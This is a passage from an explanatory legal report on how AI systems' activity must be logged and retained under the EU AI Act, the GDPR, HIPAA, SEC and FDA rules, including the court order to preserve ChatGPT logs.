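The last term is easy to get wrong because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also governs what happens to personal data when the service ends. If a vendor handles that data on a customer's behalf, the contract must let the customer choose between deletion and return. An employer that ends the service after four months and chooses deletion loses its newest log entries almost as soon as the system writes them.

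The software firm needs its own contract with the laboratory. Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. That agreement could usefully require the laboratory to return the exact model version with every response. A small employer has much less bargaining power with a large vendor, and may have to compare the logging terms of different products before buying one.

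### Can privacy law shorten the six months?

Logs often contain personal data, such as operators' names, biometric matches and whatever users typed in. Under the GDPR, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People also have a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

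On a first reading, the GDPR can override the six-month minimum. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act both apply unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data protection law. Under Article 2(7), the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions.

The GDPR sets no general time limit that could replace the six-month minimum for keeping logs. It lets a company keep personal data for as long as the company needs it, and a company with a legal duty to keep logs for six months needs them for that long. If the general principle of storage limitation alone could override the minimum, the minimum would mean little for any log that mentioned people. The right to erasure also has an exception for data that a company must process to meet an obligation under EU or member-state law.

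The rules are somewhat circular, because the GDPR allows a company to keep data that the AI Act requires it to keep, while the AI Act requires this only if data protection law doesn't provide otherwise. datenschutz notizen cautiously treats the six months as a statutory minimum that supports keeping logs, but that companies must still weigh against the particular data involved.

The most sensible solution is probably to let specific rules, but not general principles, shorten the retention period. Article 26(10) of the AI Act is such a rule. Police who use a remote biometric identification system on recorded material to search for a suspect normally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They must request it beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop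 at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. It would be strange if they could keep the same data for six months as logs. A national law that set a short, fixed period for some category of employee data would presumably prevail in the same way. No court has decided the point, since the retention duties do not yet apply.

Minimisation may matter more for what goes into a log than for how long the log is kept. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the employer after two months to erase everything it holds about them. The retention duty probably allows the employer to keep the log entry, but it doesn't cover the CV, which isn't part of the log. The employer may have to delete the CV unless it has another reason to keep it, such as defending itself against a legal claim. A reviewer could still see that applicant 211 scored 38 but could no longer check whether the score made sense.

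Replacing names with numbers reduces the privacy risk, but the entries remain personal data as long as somebody can match the numbers to people. Operators can keep the table that links numbers to names separate from the log and delete it earlier than the log itself. This also helps if the log uses a hash chain, where removing an entry can look like tampering, because the entries stay in place.

Keeping logs for longer than six months is harder to justify because the company can no longer rely on a period stated in the statute. It has to argue that the system's intended purpose requires longer retention. An employer that recruits once a year has a good argument for keeping logs for 18 months, but not for 15 years. A hospital might be able to justify a much longer period if its system could contribute to an injury that develops slowly. In either case, a privacy regulator is unlikely to accept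 "we might need it some day" as a reason.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in late 2023 for copyright infringement, which led to an unusually public fight over records that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. The Times and other publishers, who later brought their own cases, claimed among other things that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. Logs of ChatGPT's output would show whether that was true, but OpenAI's policy was to remove a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it.

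In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had still not given a satisfactory answer by 13 May, when Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied from that day until the court decided otherwise. It covered data that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or that privacy laws might have required it to delete.

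OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than anyone could read, and that both sides accepted they would have to work from a sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering work and break promises to users who had shared private matters with ChatGPT.

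The judge mainly worried that the surviving conversations would be a biased sample. In a second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) quoted a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did that, the remaining conversations would understate the infringement, even if there were billions of them.

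OpenAI answered that the publishers had no evidence that users had deleted conversations to cover their tracks. That was a fair point, but the best evidence would have been in the deleted conversations. Keeping them long enough to compare them with the rest was a reasonable way to find out, and the judge asked both sides to propose a method. OpenAI's objection was stronger for the API, because customers there could not select particular logs for deletion to cover their tracks.

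At a hearing on 27 May, the judge endorsed a sampling proposal from OpenAI. The judge also said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), and clarified that it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. The order still covered API data, except for customers with zero retention, who had no data to preserve. OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected its objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

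The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output logs of accounts linked to a list of websites the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

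The agreement does not explain its exception for European data, but a conflict with the GDPR may be the reason. For more than four months, a US court had required OpenAI to keep conversations that European users might have had a right to erase. The GDPR's exception to this right for legal obligations covers only those in EU or member-state law, so a US order doesn't qualify, although a separate exception for legal claims might have applied. OpenAI included the question of whether the order violated the GDPR in its own list of questions, but did not answer yes or no. It replied that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

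The dispute over the logs continued after the order ended. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

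The publishers asked for sanctions in July. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. The publishers also thought an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-chat sample. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

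### What a missing log can cost

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, including the duties to keep logs. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that recreates lost logs and submits them as the originals could face this second fine.

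The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching the storage limitation principle is higher, at €20 million or 4% of turnover. On paper, a company therefore risks a larger fine by keeping logs too long than by deleting them too early. These are only maximums, but they may well influence a cautious legal department.

Losing a lawsuit could cost more than either fine. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Under Article 9, a person who has presented a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes the presumption as rebuttable, so the manufacturer can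 still try to prove that the product was not defective, though that would be difficult without the log.

However, the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. A provider that deleted an entry in month seven under a sensible retention schedule could argue that it had nothing to disclose and that the presumption should not apply. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had deleted the entry in month three, in breach of Article 19. The Directive doesn't expressly settle either case.

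Other presumptions may help the claimant, including a presumption of defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under a recital to the Directive, this includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. A provider that never built the logging function required by Article 12 could therefore face this presumption once that article applies.

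According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a further presumption is available when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm. A missing log can add to that difficulty. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this test, which might not be compatible with the Directive.

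Handing over a huge raw log file may not be enough in a lawsuit. Courts must be able to order a party to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, where that is appropriate and proportionate, and Reed Smith expects this may require compiling or classifying the evidence. A log full of unexplained status codes could leave a provider with a lot of work to do during the case.

These rules would do little to help the rejected job applicant, because the Directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for a lost interview. The Directive matters far more to the provider of an AI system in a medical device or a lift.

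The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text. Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many will probably miss that date. When Reed Smith counted in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A directive alone does not normally create claims between private parties, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national rules for a while.

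Under the Directive, the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could spend most of that time unable to show what its system did. But logs can prove a defect as easily as disprove one, so some providers may prefer not to keep them.

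## Audit controls under the US health privacy rules (HIPAA)

US hospitals have had to log activity in their patient record systems since April 2005, more than 22 years before Article 12 of the AI Act is due to apply. The duty comes from the Security Rule, the part of the HIPAA regulations that deals with electronic patient data. The health department, HHS, published the rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, long before hospitals could use AI agents for chart work. The rule still applies to these agents because it covers any information system that contains or uses patient data.

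### Who must comply, and for which data

The Security Rule binds covered entities and their business associates, two terms set out in eCFR's *Definitions*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations. A covered entity is one of the following:

- a health plan, such as an insurer
- a healthcare provider that sends health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims
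- a clearinghouse, which converts health data between standard and non-standard formats.

A business associate is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. A subcontractor that takes on some of that work for a business associate is also a business associate.

Suppose a software firm runs an agent that drafts referrals for a hospital, using a model on an AI laboratory's servers. The hospital is a covered entity, and the firm is a business associate. The laboratory is also a business associate because it receives patient data on the firm's behalf. All three must follow the Security Rule. If the hospital ran the agent and the model on its own servers, and neither supplier handled patient data, only the hospital would have to comply. Unlike the AI Act, HIPAA does not impose a logging duty on a company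 merely for making a product, so a hospital that buys an agent with poor logging has to solve the problem itself.

Protected health information is information that a healthcare provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse has created or received about a person's health, care or payment for care. It must identify the person, or be something that someone could reasonably be expected to use to identify them. It is electronic if a computer stores or transmits it. The definition includes demographic details, so a name on a clinic's appointment list qualifies.

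The rule excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, so it probably doesn't cover a hospital's CV-screening assistant. It also usually doesn't protect a patient who pastes a test result into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot company isn't acting for a covered entity.

### A duty to record and to examine

The audit controls standard, a single sentence at 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires organisations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use electronic protected health ..." (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*).

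A hospital that logs everything but never reads the logs has therefore met only half of the standard. Because of the words "or use", the standard also covers an AI harness that fetches a chart, passes it to a model and keeps no copy, so the hospital has to record and examine what that harness does.

The audit controls standard is mandatory, though an organisation may consider its size, costs, technical capabilities and risks when it decides how to comply. By contrast, many of the Security Rule's detailed specifications are "addressable", which means that an organisation may decide against one that would be unreasonable in its circumstances. It must then document why and adopt an equivalent measure if that is reasonable.

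Other provisions fill in some of what the sentence leaves out:

| Provision | What it requires | What it means for logs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity review, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs, access reports and incident reports | Somebody must read the logs routinely, even if nothing seems wrong |
| Unique user identification, 164.312(a)(2)(i) | A unique name or number for tracking each user's identity | A reviewer can trace an entry to one user |
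| Integrity, 164.312(c) | Policies and procedures to protect patient data from improper alteration or destruction | Protects a log only if the log itself contains patient data |
| Documentation, 164.316(b) | Keeping policies, procedures and certain records for six years | Whether this includes raw logs is open to argument |

Many log entries do contain patient data, since they record whose chart someone opened. Even for these entries, an electronic mechanism to detect unauthorised changes is only addressable. In its 2017 guidance on audit controls, HHS urged organisations to protect their logs and strictly limit who can see them. But the Security Rule, like Article 12, does not explicitly require tamper-evident logs.

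### Do the six years cover raw logs?

An organisation must keep its Security Rule documentation for six years after creating it, or after it was last in effect, whichever is later. Compliance specialists disagree about whether this applies to the log entries themselves, and the audit firm I.S. Partners calls the answer "not black and white".

The six-year retention rule covers written policies and procedures, as well as a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. On a broad reading, this includes logs, because they are written records of activity, so the organisation must keep them for six years. On a narrow reading, it doesn't include logs, because the audit controls standard requires organisations to record activity but not to document it. The six years would then apply to an organisation's logging policy but not to the log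 entries made under it.

The narrow reading, under which not every log must be kept for six years, seems better, though the distinction between recording and documenting is thin. HHS's proposed rewrite of the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would require organisations to keep each type of log for as long as is "reasonable and appropriate", and suggests that audit trails and incident reports might need different periods. That would be an odd way to strengthen the rule if every log already had to be kept for six years. But the proposal also describes organisations as having to document each activity that the rule requires, which gives the broad reading some support.

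Some organisations keep raw logs for much less than six years. Stanford University's audit controls policy, *HIPAA Security*, requires log files to be kept at least until somebody has reviewed them and documented the review. That could be too short if the reviewer missed something. The Security Rule requires organisations to document security incidents and their outcomes, so the six-year requirement clearly covers those records, and it would be sensible to keep the log entries that support them for just as long.

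### Three kinds of audit trail

The HHS guidance describes three kinds of audit trail:

- An application audit trail records what people do inside a program, including which files they open and close, and which patient records they create, read, edit or delete.
- A system-level audit trail records successful and failed attempts to log on, with the username, the date and time, the device, and the application that the person tried to reach.
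- A user audit trail follows one user's activity, including the commands that the user gave directly and the patient files that the user opened.

These are examples of what an organisation might collect. The rule does not specify which data to collect or how often to review them, so HHS expects each organisation to decide based on its own risk analysis and the capabilities of its systems. HHS calls for regular review during normal operation, and particularly after a security incident.

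As with Article 12, this flexibility makes it hard to know in advance which audit controls are enough. Much of what hospitals know about the minimum comes from cases where HHS thought someone had fallen short of it.

### Logs that nobody read

The best-known of these cases involved Memorial Healthcare System, a non-profit that runs six hospitals in South Florida. Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle potential violations and agreed to a corrective action plan, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

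The case involved the data of 115,143 people. For about a year, somebody had used a former employee's login every day to access patient records. Memorial kept records of activity in its systems but did not review them regularly.

A login used every working day looks like normal staff activity, so a reviewer searching only for strange behaviour might have missed it. Comparing active logins with a list of current staff would have been more likely to reveal the problem. The case suggests that a hospital needs to decide what its reviewers should look for, as well as how often.

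In its 2025 proposal, HHS describes other cases in which it suspected a failure to review system activity. For six months, employees at a large healthcare provider looked at accounts they had no reason to open, and they sold the data of more than 12,000 patients to an identity theft ring. At a business associate, intruders went unnoticed for over 20 months, until a ransomware attack encrypted the data of more than 200,000 people. The second case is also a good reason to keep logs for more than a few months.

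### Forty charts under one login

Regular review works only if the entries identify who acted. Suppose a nurse logs on to the hospital's record system in the morning and asks an AI agent to draft referrals for forty patients. The agent works through the nurse's open session. The (invented) log might look like this:

```
time      user        device     action       record
09:14:02  nurse-0417  ward3-07   open chart   patient 70211
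09:14:05  nurse-0417  ward3-07   open chart   patient 70388
09:14:08  nurse-0417  ward3-07   open chart   patient 70402
          ... 37 more charts ...
09:16:31  nurse-0417  ward3-07   save drafts  40 referrals
```

Every log line identifies the account correctly, but a reader would conclude that the nurse had opened forty charts in two minutes. The speed suggests that software was involved, but it would be weaker evidence if the agent worked more slowly or if the nurse was also using the record system at the time.

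Suppose that patient 70388 is the nurse's neighbour and didn't need a referral. The nurse may have added the neighbour to the list out of curiosity, or opened the chart by hand while the agent was working. The agent may also have confused two patients with similar names. The log would be the same in all three cases. The Security Rule requires the hospital to sanction staff who break its security policies. The hospital would have to decide whether to discipline the nurse without knowing who had opened the chart.

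The rule doesn't make clear who the "user" is. eCFR defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", and a person as a human being, a company or some other entity. An agent is software and doesn't fit easily into either definition. The obvious user is the nurse. If the software firm runs the agent on its own servers, the firm is arguably the user, since it is a company with authorised access.

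On either view, the duty to give each user a unique identifier doesn't expressly extend to the agent. However, the access control standard requires hospitals to limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. A hospital that gave rights to the nurse but never considered the agent may therefore already have a compliance problem. It would also struggle to argue that the identifier nurse-0417 tracks the identity of one user when both the nurse and the agent work under it.

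Separating the nurse from the agent takes several changes. The agent needs its own account, with access only to what it needs for referrals. Each entry must also identify the person for whom the agent is working. If every nurse's requests ran through one account called "referral-agent", the hospital would know that the agent had opened the chart but not who had asked it to. A task number should link the entries to the original request, including the list of patients. The second line of the log would then become:

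```
time        09:14:05
user        referral-agent-02 (software)
acting for  nurse-0417
task        8831: draft referrals for 40 listed patients
action      open chart
record      patient 70388
```

If patient 70388 was on the nurse's list, the hospital can ask the nurse why. If not, the agent made a mistake or got the wrong instruction from another source. The record system that receives the agent's requests should write the log entry and take the "acting for" field from the login that started the task. When the nurse later reads and signs a referral, the record system should log that under the nurse's own account, so that the approval isn't mistaken for the agent's action.

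A smaller change that would help a little is to log the program or command that started each event, as well as the user ID. The Stanford University policy includes both fields. If the agent connects to the record system through its own software, the program field could reveal the agent even under the nurse's login. It wouldn't help if the agent operates the same screens as the nurse, because the program would be the same for both.

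Separate accounts also make routine review easier. Opening forty charts in two minutes may be normal for the agent but should trigger an alert if a nurse does it. If they shared a login, the hospital would have to accept constant false alarms or raise the alert threshold so far that it would miss a nurse who was snooping.

### Prompts and outputs

To draft a referral, the harness sends the model a prompt containing the patient's name, symptoms and test results. Both the prompt and the draft the model returns are electronic protected health information, even if they exist for only a few seconds, because the definition depends on what the information is about and where it came from.

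Removing the name isn't necessarily enough. A prompt about a 94-year-old with a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient.

Systems that handle these prompts, including the software firm's and the laboratory's, therefore need audit controls. A laboratory that promises to keep no inputs or outputs still receives them, so it remains a business associate. The hospital needs a written contract in which the software firm agrees to safeguard the data, and the firm needs one with the laboratory. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account, no such contract covers the data, and the hospital's logs may show only that the doctor opened the chart.

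The rule requires a record of activity, not the text of every prompt. An entry could state that the agent sent part of chart 70388 to a named model at 09:14. A hospital that keeps only such entries stores less patient data, but may be unable to find out why a referral mentioned the wrong drug. Keeping the full text lets the hospital investigate the error, but creates a second store of patient data to protect. The hospital then has to log each time someone opens a saved prompt, just as it does for a chart.

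Keeping the prompts for at least a few months seems worth the extra risk for agents that draft clinical documents. The chart may change after the agent reads it, so the prompt can be the only evidence of what the model was given.

### The 2025 proposal

HHS published its proposal to rewrite the Security Rule on 6 January 2025, two weeks before the change of administration. It would rename the audit controls standard "audit trail and system log controls" and make it much more specific. Organisations would have to:

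- monitor all activity in their relevant systems in real time, and alert staff to signs of unauthorised people or actions
- record all of that activity in real time
- keep the records for the period set by their own written policies
- test these controls at least once every 12 months.

Each organisation would have to record activity in the relevant systems, including creating, opening, receiving, sending, changing, copying and deleting patient data or other information. The standard would also cover systems that hold no patient data but could affect its security. The records would need enough detail for the organisation to understand what a particular activity was.

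HHS wants real-time monitoring because a later review leaves patient data exposed until someone finds the problem. Organisations would still have to review their logs and document each review. In HHS's examples, a large organisation uses software to search its combined logs for suspicious patterns, and staff at a small one read the log files several times a week. The small organisation would apparently need monitoring software too, since the real-time requirement has no exception for size.

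For AI agents, the most important change may be in the provision on unique identification. HHS would require a unique identifier for every user and every "technology asset", which it says includes software programs. The log would then have to distinguish the referral agent from the nurse, regardless of which one was the "user". The activity review would also cover the actions of both people and technology assets.

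The proposed logging requirements do not explicitly include tamper evidence. Deletions of information from a relevant system would have to be recorded, which should include deletions of log entries stored there, but someone able to erase the log might also be able to erase the record of the deletion.

The healthcare industry objected mainly to the cost of the whole proposal, which would also require encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions. ADA News' *Association expresses opposition to proposed HIPAA cybersecurity rule* reports that a coalition of industry groups called the government's cost estimate of $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in years two to five "woefully inadequate". The coalition also argued that the rule would be a significant burden without improving cybersecurity. Becker's Hospital Review's *57 health systems ask HHS to rescind cybersecurity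 rule* reports that hospitals thought the timelines unreasonable for organisations with complex technology.

In a December 2025 letter published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2025), about 100 organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal immediately and work with the industry on a different approach.

The cost objection is probably strongest for small practices, which may have nobody to respond to an alert at night. It is weaker against the unique identifier, because a hospital that can create an account for a new nurse can usually create one for an agent, although adding an "acting for" field may require work from the record system's vendor.

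HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has since moved it to its list of "long-term actions", with a projected date of July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that HHS has given no reason for the move and that these dates are estimates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes a materially revised rule as the most likely outcome and adoption of the unchanged proposal as very unlikely.

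HHS published a major HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* explains that it changes the Privacy Rule, for example by giving patients faster access to their records, and leaves the separate Security Rule unchanged. Some people have nonetheless described the new rule as a security update.

If HHS publishes the final rule in July 2027 and keeps its proposed timetable, organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply, until late February or March 2028. Until then, the one-sentence standard from 2003 still applies, and a hospital that lets an AI agent work under a nurse's login has to judge for itself whether its logs are good enough.

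## Record-keeping rules for securities, medicines, automated driving and hiring

Under HIPAA, a hospital decides for itself how good its logs must be. US securities law gives stockbroking firms less discretion. It sets retention periods for different types of record and specifies what the storage system must do when someone changes one. Regulators of medicines and automated cars also set integrity requirements, while California's hiring rules mostly concern retention. Only the driving and hiring rules deal specifically with automated systems. The securities and medicines rules apply to AI because they cover a firm's records regardless of the software it uses.

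### Securities: two ways to store a record

Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, lists the records that broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) must make. Rule 17a-4 governs how they keep them. Under its current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm must keep its main trading and account ledgers for at least six years. It must keep many other records, including business communications and the memorandum of each customer order, for at least three years. The firm must keep all of these easily accessible for the first two years.

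If an AI agent buys 500 shares for a customer, the firm must record the order just as it would for a human trader. But the rules define records by the firm's business activities, so they don't expressly require a log of the searches and abandoned plans that led to the order. Article 12 of the AI Act instead defines records by the system's behaviour, without giving a fixed list of them.

The storage requirements are much more precise. Before the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022, firms that kept electronic records had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. According to a compliance guide from the SEC, the amendments kept WORM as an option and added an alternative based on an audit trail. Under the alternative, a firm may alter a record, but its system must keep a time-stamped trail of:

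- every change to the record and every deletion, including partial ones
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who did it, "if applicable"
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Suppose the share price jumps in the afternoon and a trader changes the agent's order from 500 shares to 5,000. The (invented) trail might look like this:

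```
time                  action   by           quantity
2026-11-12T14:30:07Z  create   agent-12     500
2026-11-12T16:05:41Z  modify   trader-0093  5,000
```

An examiner can see the original order, when it changed and who changed it. In a WORM system, the trader couldn't have changed the record, and any correction would have to be a new record alongside the old one. Firms that choose WORM also need an audit system that tracks who enters or changes records, and they must keep its results for as long as the records themselves.

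The rule is weakest on the first item in that trail, which must identify an "individual". An AI agent isn't one, so a firm could argue that it may leave the field blank when software creates a record. That would be a poor choice because, as in the hospital, nobody could later tell the agent's work from a colleague's.

Neither option ensures that a record is correct. If the agent's order memorandum names the wrong customer, WORM storage will preserve the error. The storage system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, but that check doesn't cover whether the records were correct before they were stored.

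Rule 17a-4 also covers records held by a vendor, which the AI Act addresses only by requiring deployers to keep logs under their "control". A broker-dealer remains responsible for its records even if a vendor stores them. The vendor must normally file an undertaking with the SEC that the records belong to the broker-dealer and that it will let the SEC examine them. A simpler undertaking is available if the broker-dealer can regularly access the records without the vendor's help. An employer renting a CV-screening assistant in Europe has to negotiate for that kind of access.

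Firms must also be ready at all times to immediately give regulators any electronic record they request. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US broker-dealers, describes in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) how some firms test their storage vendors by posing as the regulator and asking for records, which it lists as an effective practice. FINRA also found firms that had not properly checked whether their vendors could meet the rules.

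### Is a prompt a record?

AI agents are already common enough in finance for their records to matter. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) cites a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists types of agents that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including some that look for market manipulation and others that design trading strategies and execute the trades.

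Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep communications that relate to their "business as such", a phrase the SEC has never defined clearly. As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether a prompt or its output qualifies, according to Duane Morris. In September, *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) still treated that as an open question, along with when an agent's activity becomes a record.

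Securities record-keeping rules are easiest to apply to chatbots that talk to customers. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, cites FINRA guidance that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them, and must keep records of the communications available to investors.

A prompt that stays inside the firm is the hard case. Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account and doesn't save the conversation. The procedure turns out to be defective, and FINRA wants to know who wrote it.

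One argument against treating the conversation as a record is that people issue commands to software rather than communicate with it, so a prompt is like a search query or an instruction to a spreadsheet. Another is that the firm's business "as such" is trading securities, not compliance work. Diamond and Sheridan note that a federal court rejected a similar argument from Arete Wealth Management in February 2026. Arete had claimed, among other things, that it didn't have to keep certain text messages about compliance matters.

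On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt to a public AI service is an indirect communication with the company that runs it, because the company's staff may read it. This argument seems weak because whether a prompt counts as a communication would then depend on whose servers the model runs on, and a document saved in cloud storage could count too. Their better argument, based on the rule's purpose, is that the conversation could show an examiner how much care went into the procedure. But many things would be useful to an examiner without being communications.

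The comparison with a search query also fails when a prompt can cause a trade. If an adviser tells an agent to sell a customer's bonds when the yield reaches 5%, the prompt works as an instruction to trade. Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of each brokerage order and of other instructions to buy or sell, even if no trade follows, so the firm would probably have to record the prompt's substance whether or not the prompt counted as a communication.

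In its 2026 report, FINRA says that firms using generative AI "may want to consider" monitoring prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of them and tracking which model version the firm used and when. For agents, firms may consider how to track actions and decisions, since complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, has likewise told a conference that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Neither statement helps a firm that can't tell what its existing obligations are.

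The wording may change. In April 2025, FINRA asked its members what problems the undefined phrase "business as such" caused, and what difficulties they had in keeping records of AI chatbots, meeting transcripts and summaries. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC put a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase on its agenda for October 2026. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it may soon propose lighter record-keeping duties for investment advisers. Advisers have their own rule, so that change would not settle what the phrase means for broker-dealers.

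Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely to impose large fines over unsaved prompts under its present leadership, but they advise risk-averse firms to consider limiting staff to approved tools that save prompts and responses. This seems right, because a firm examined in 2029 can't recover prompts it failed to save in 2026, and different commissioners may be in charge by then.

### Medicines: the computer keeps the trail

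The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug makers to keep records such as the production history of each batch. Part 11 of its regulations governs those records when they are electronic. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* covers systems in which the people responsible for the records also control access. Its paragraph (e) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to independently record" when operators make entries and when records are created, modified or deleted.

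The word "independently" is important because it requires the computer to record a change and its time without relying on the user to report it. If a technician measures the purity of a batch, gets a failing result and replaces it with a passing one from a second test, the computer must record the replacement. The rule also prohibits changes from obscuring earlier information, so the failing result must remain visible. An inspector can then ask for an explanation, which may be innocent, such as a dirty instrument.

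Paragraph (a) also requires a company to validate its system to ensure, among other things, that the system can "discern invalid or altered records". This is about as close as any of these rules comes to explicitly requiring tamper evidence, although it doesn't specify how the system should detect an alteration.

The audit trail must last at least as long as the record it describes, and the FDA must be able to review and copy it. Drug makers generally have to keep batch records until a year after the batch expires. For tablets that expire in June 2029, the company would need to keep both the batch record and its trail until June 2030. This is neater than a fixed number of months, which could let a company lawfully delete the trail while it still has the record.

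It is less clear how paragraph (e) applies to an AI agent that edits a batch record. An "operator" is presumably a person. If "operator" describes both the entries and the actions, an agent's edits might fall outside the requirement. If it describes only the entries, every action that changes a record counts, whoever or whatever performs it. The second reading fits the purpose better, since the first would let a company avoid the audit trail by giving the work to software. Paragraph (e) expressly requires only the date and time, not the operator's identity, though most companies record it and other paragraphs limit access to authorised individuals.

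The audit trail requirement in 21 CFR Part 11 has been in force since 1997, but Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, calls it one of the most under-implemented in the industry. Buta says that many teams consider it met once they log who changed what and when. The FDA may share some of the blame, because its enforcement policy was less strict than the regulation's text. In 2003 guidance, it said it intended to use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit trail requirements, though it still expected companies to comply with the underlying rules on drug records.

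### The EU's unfinished annexes

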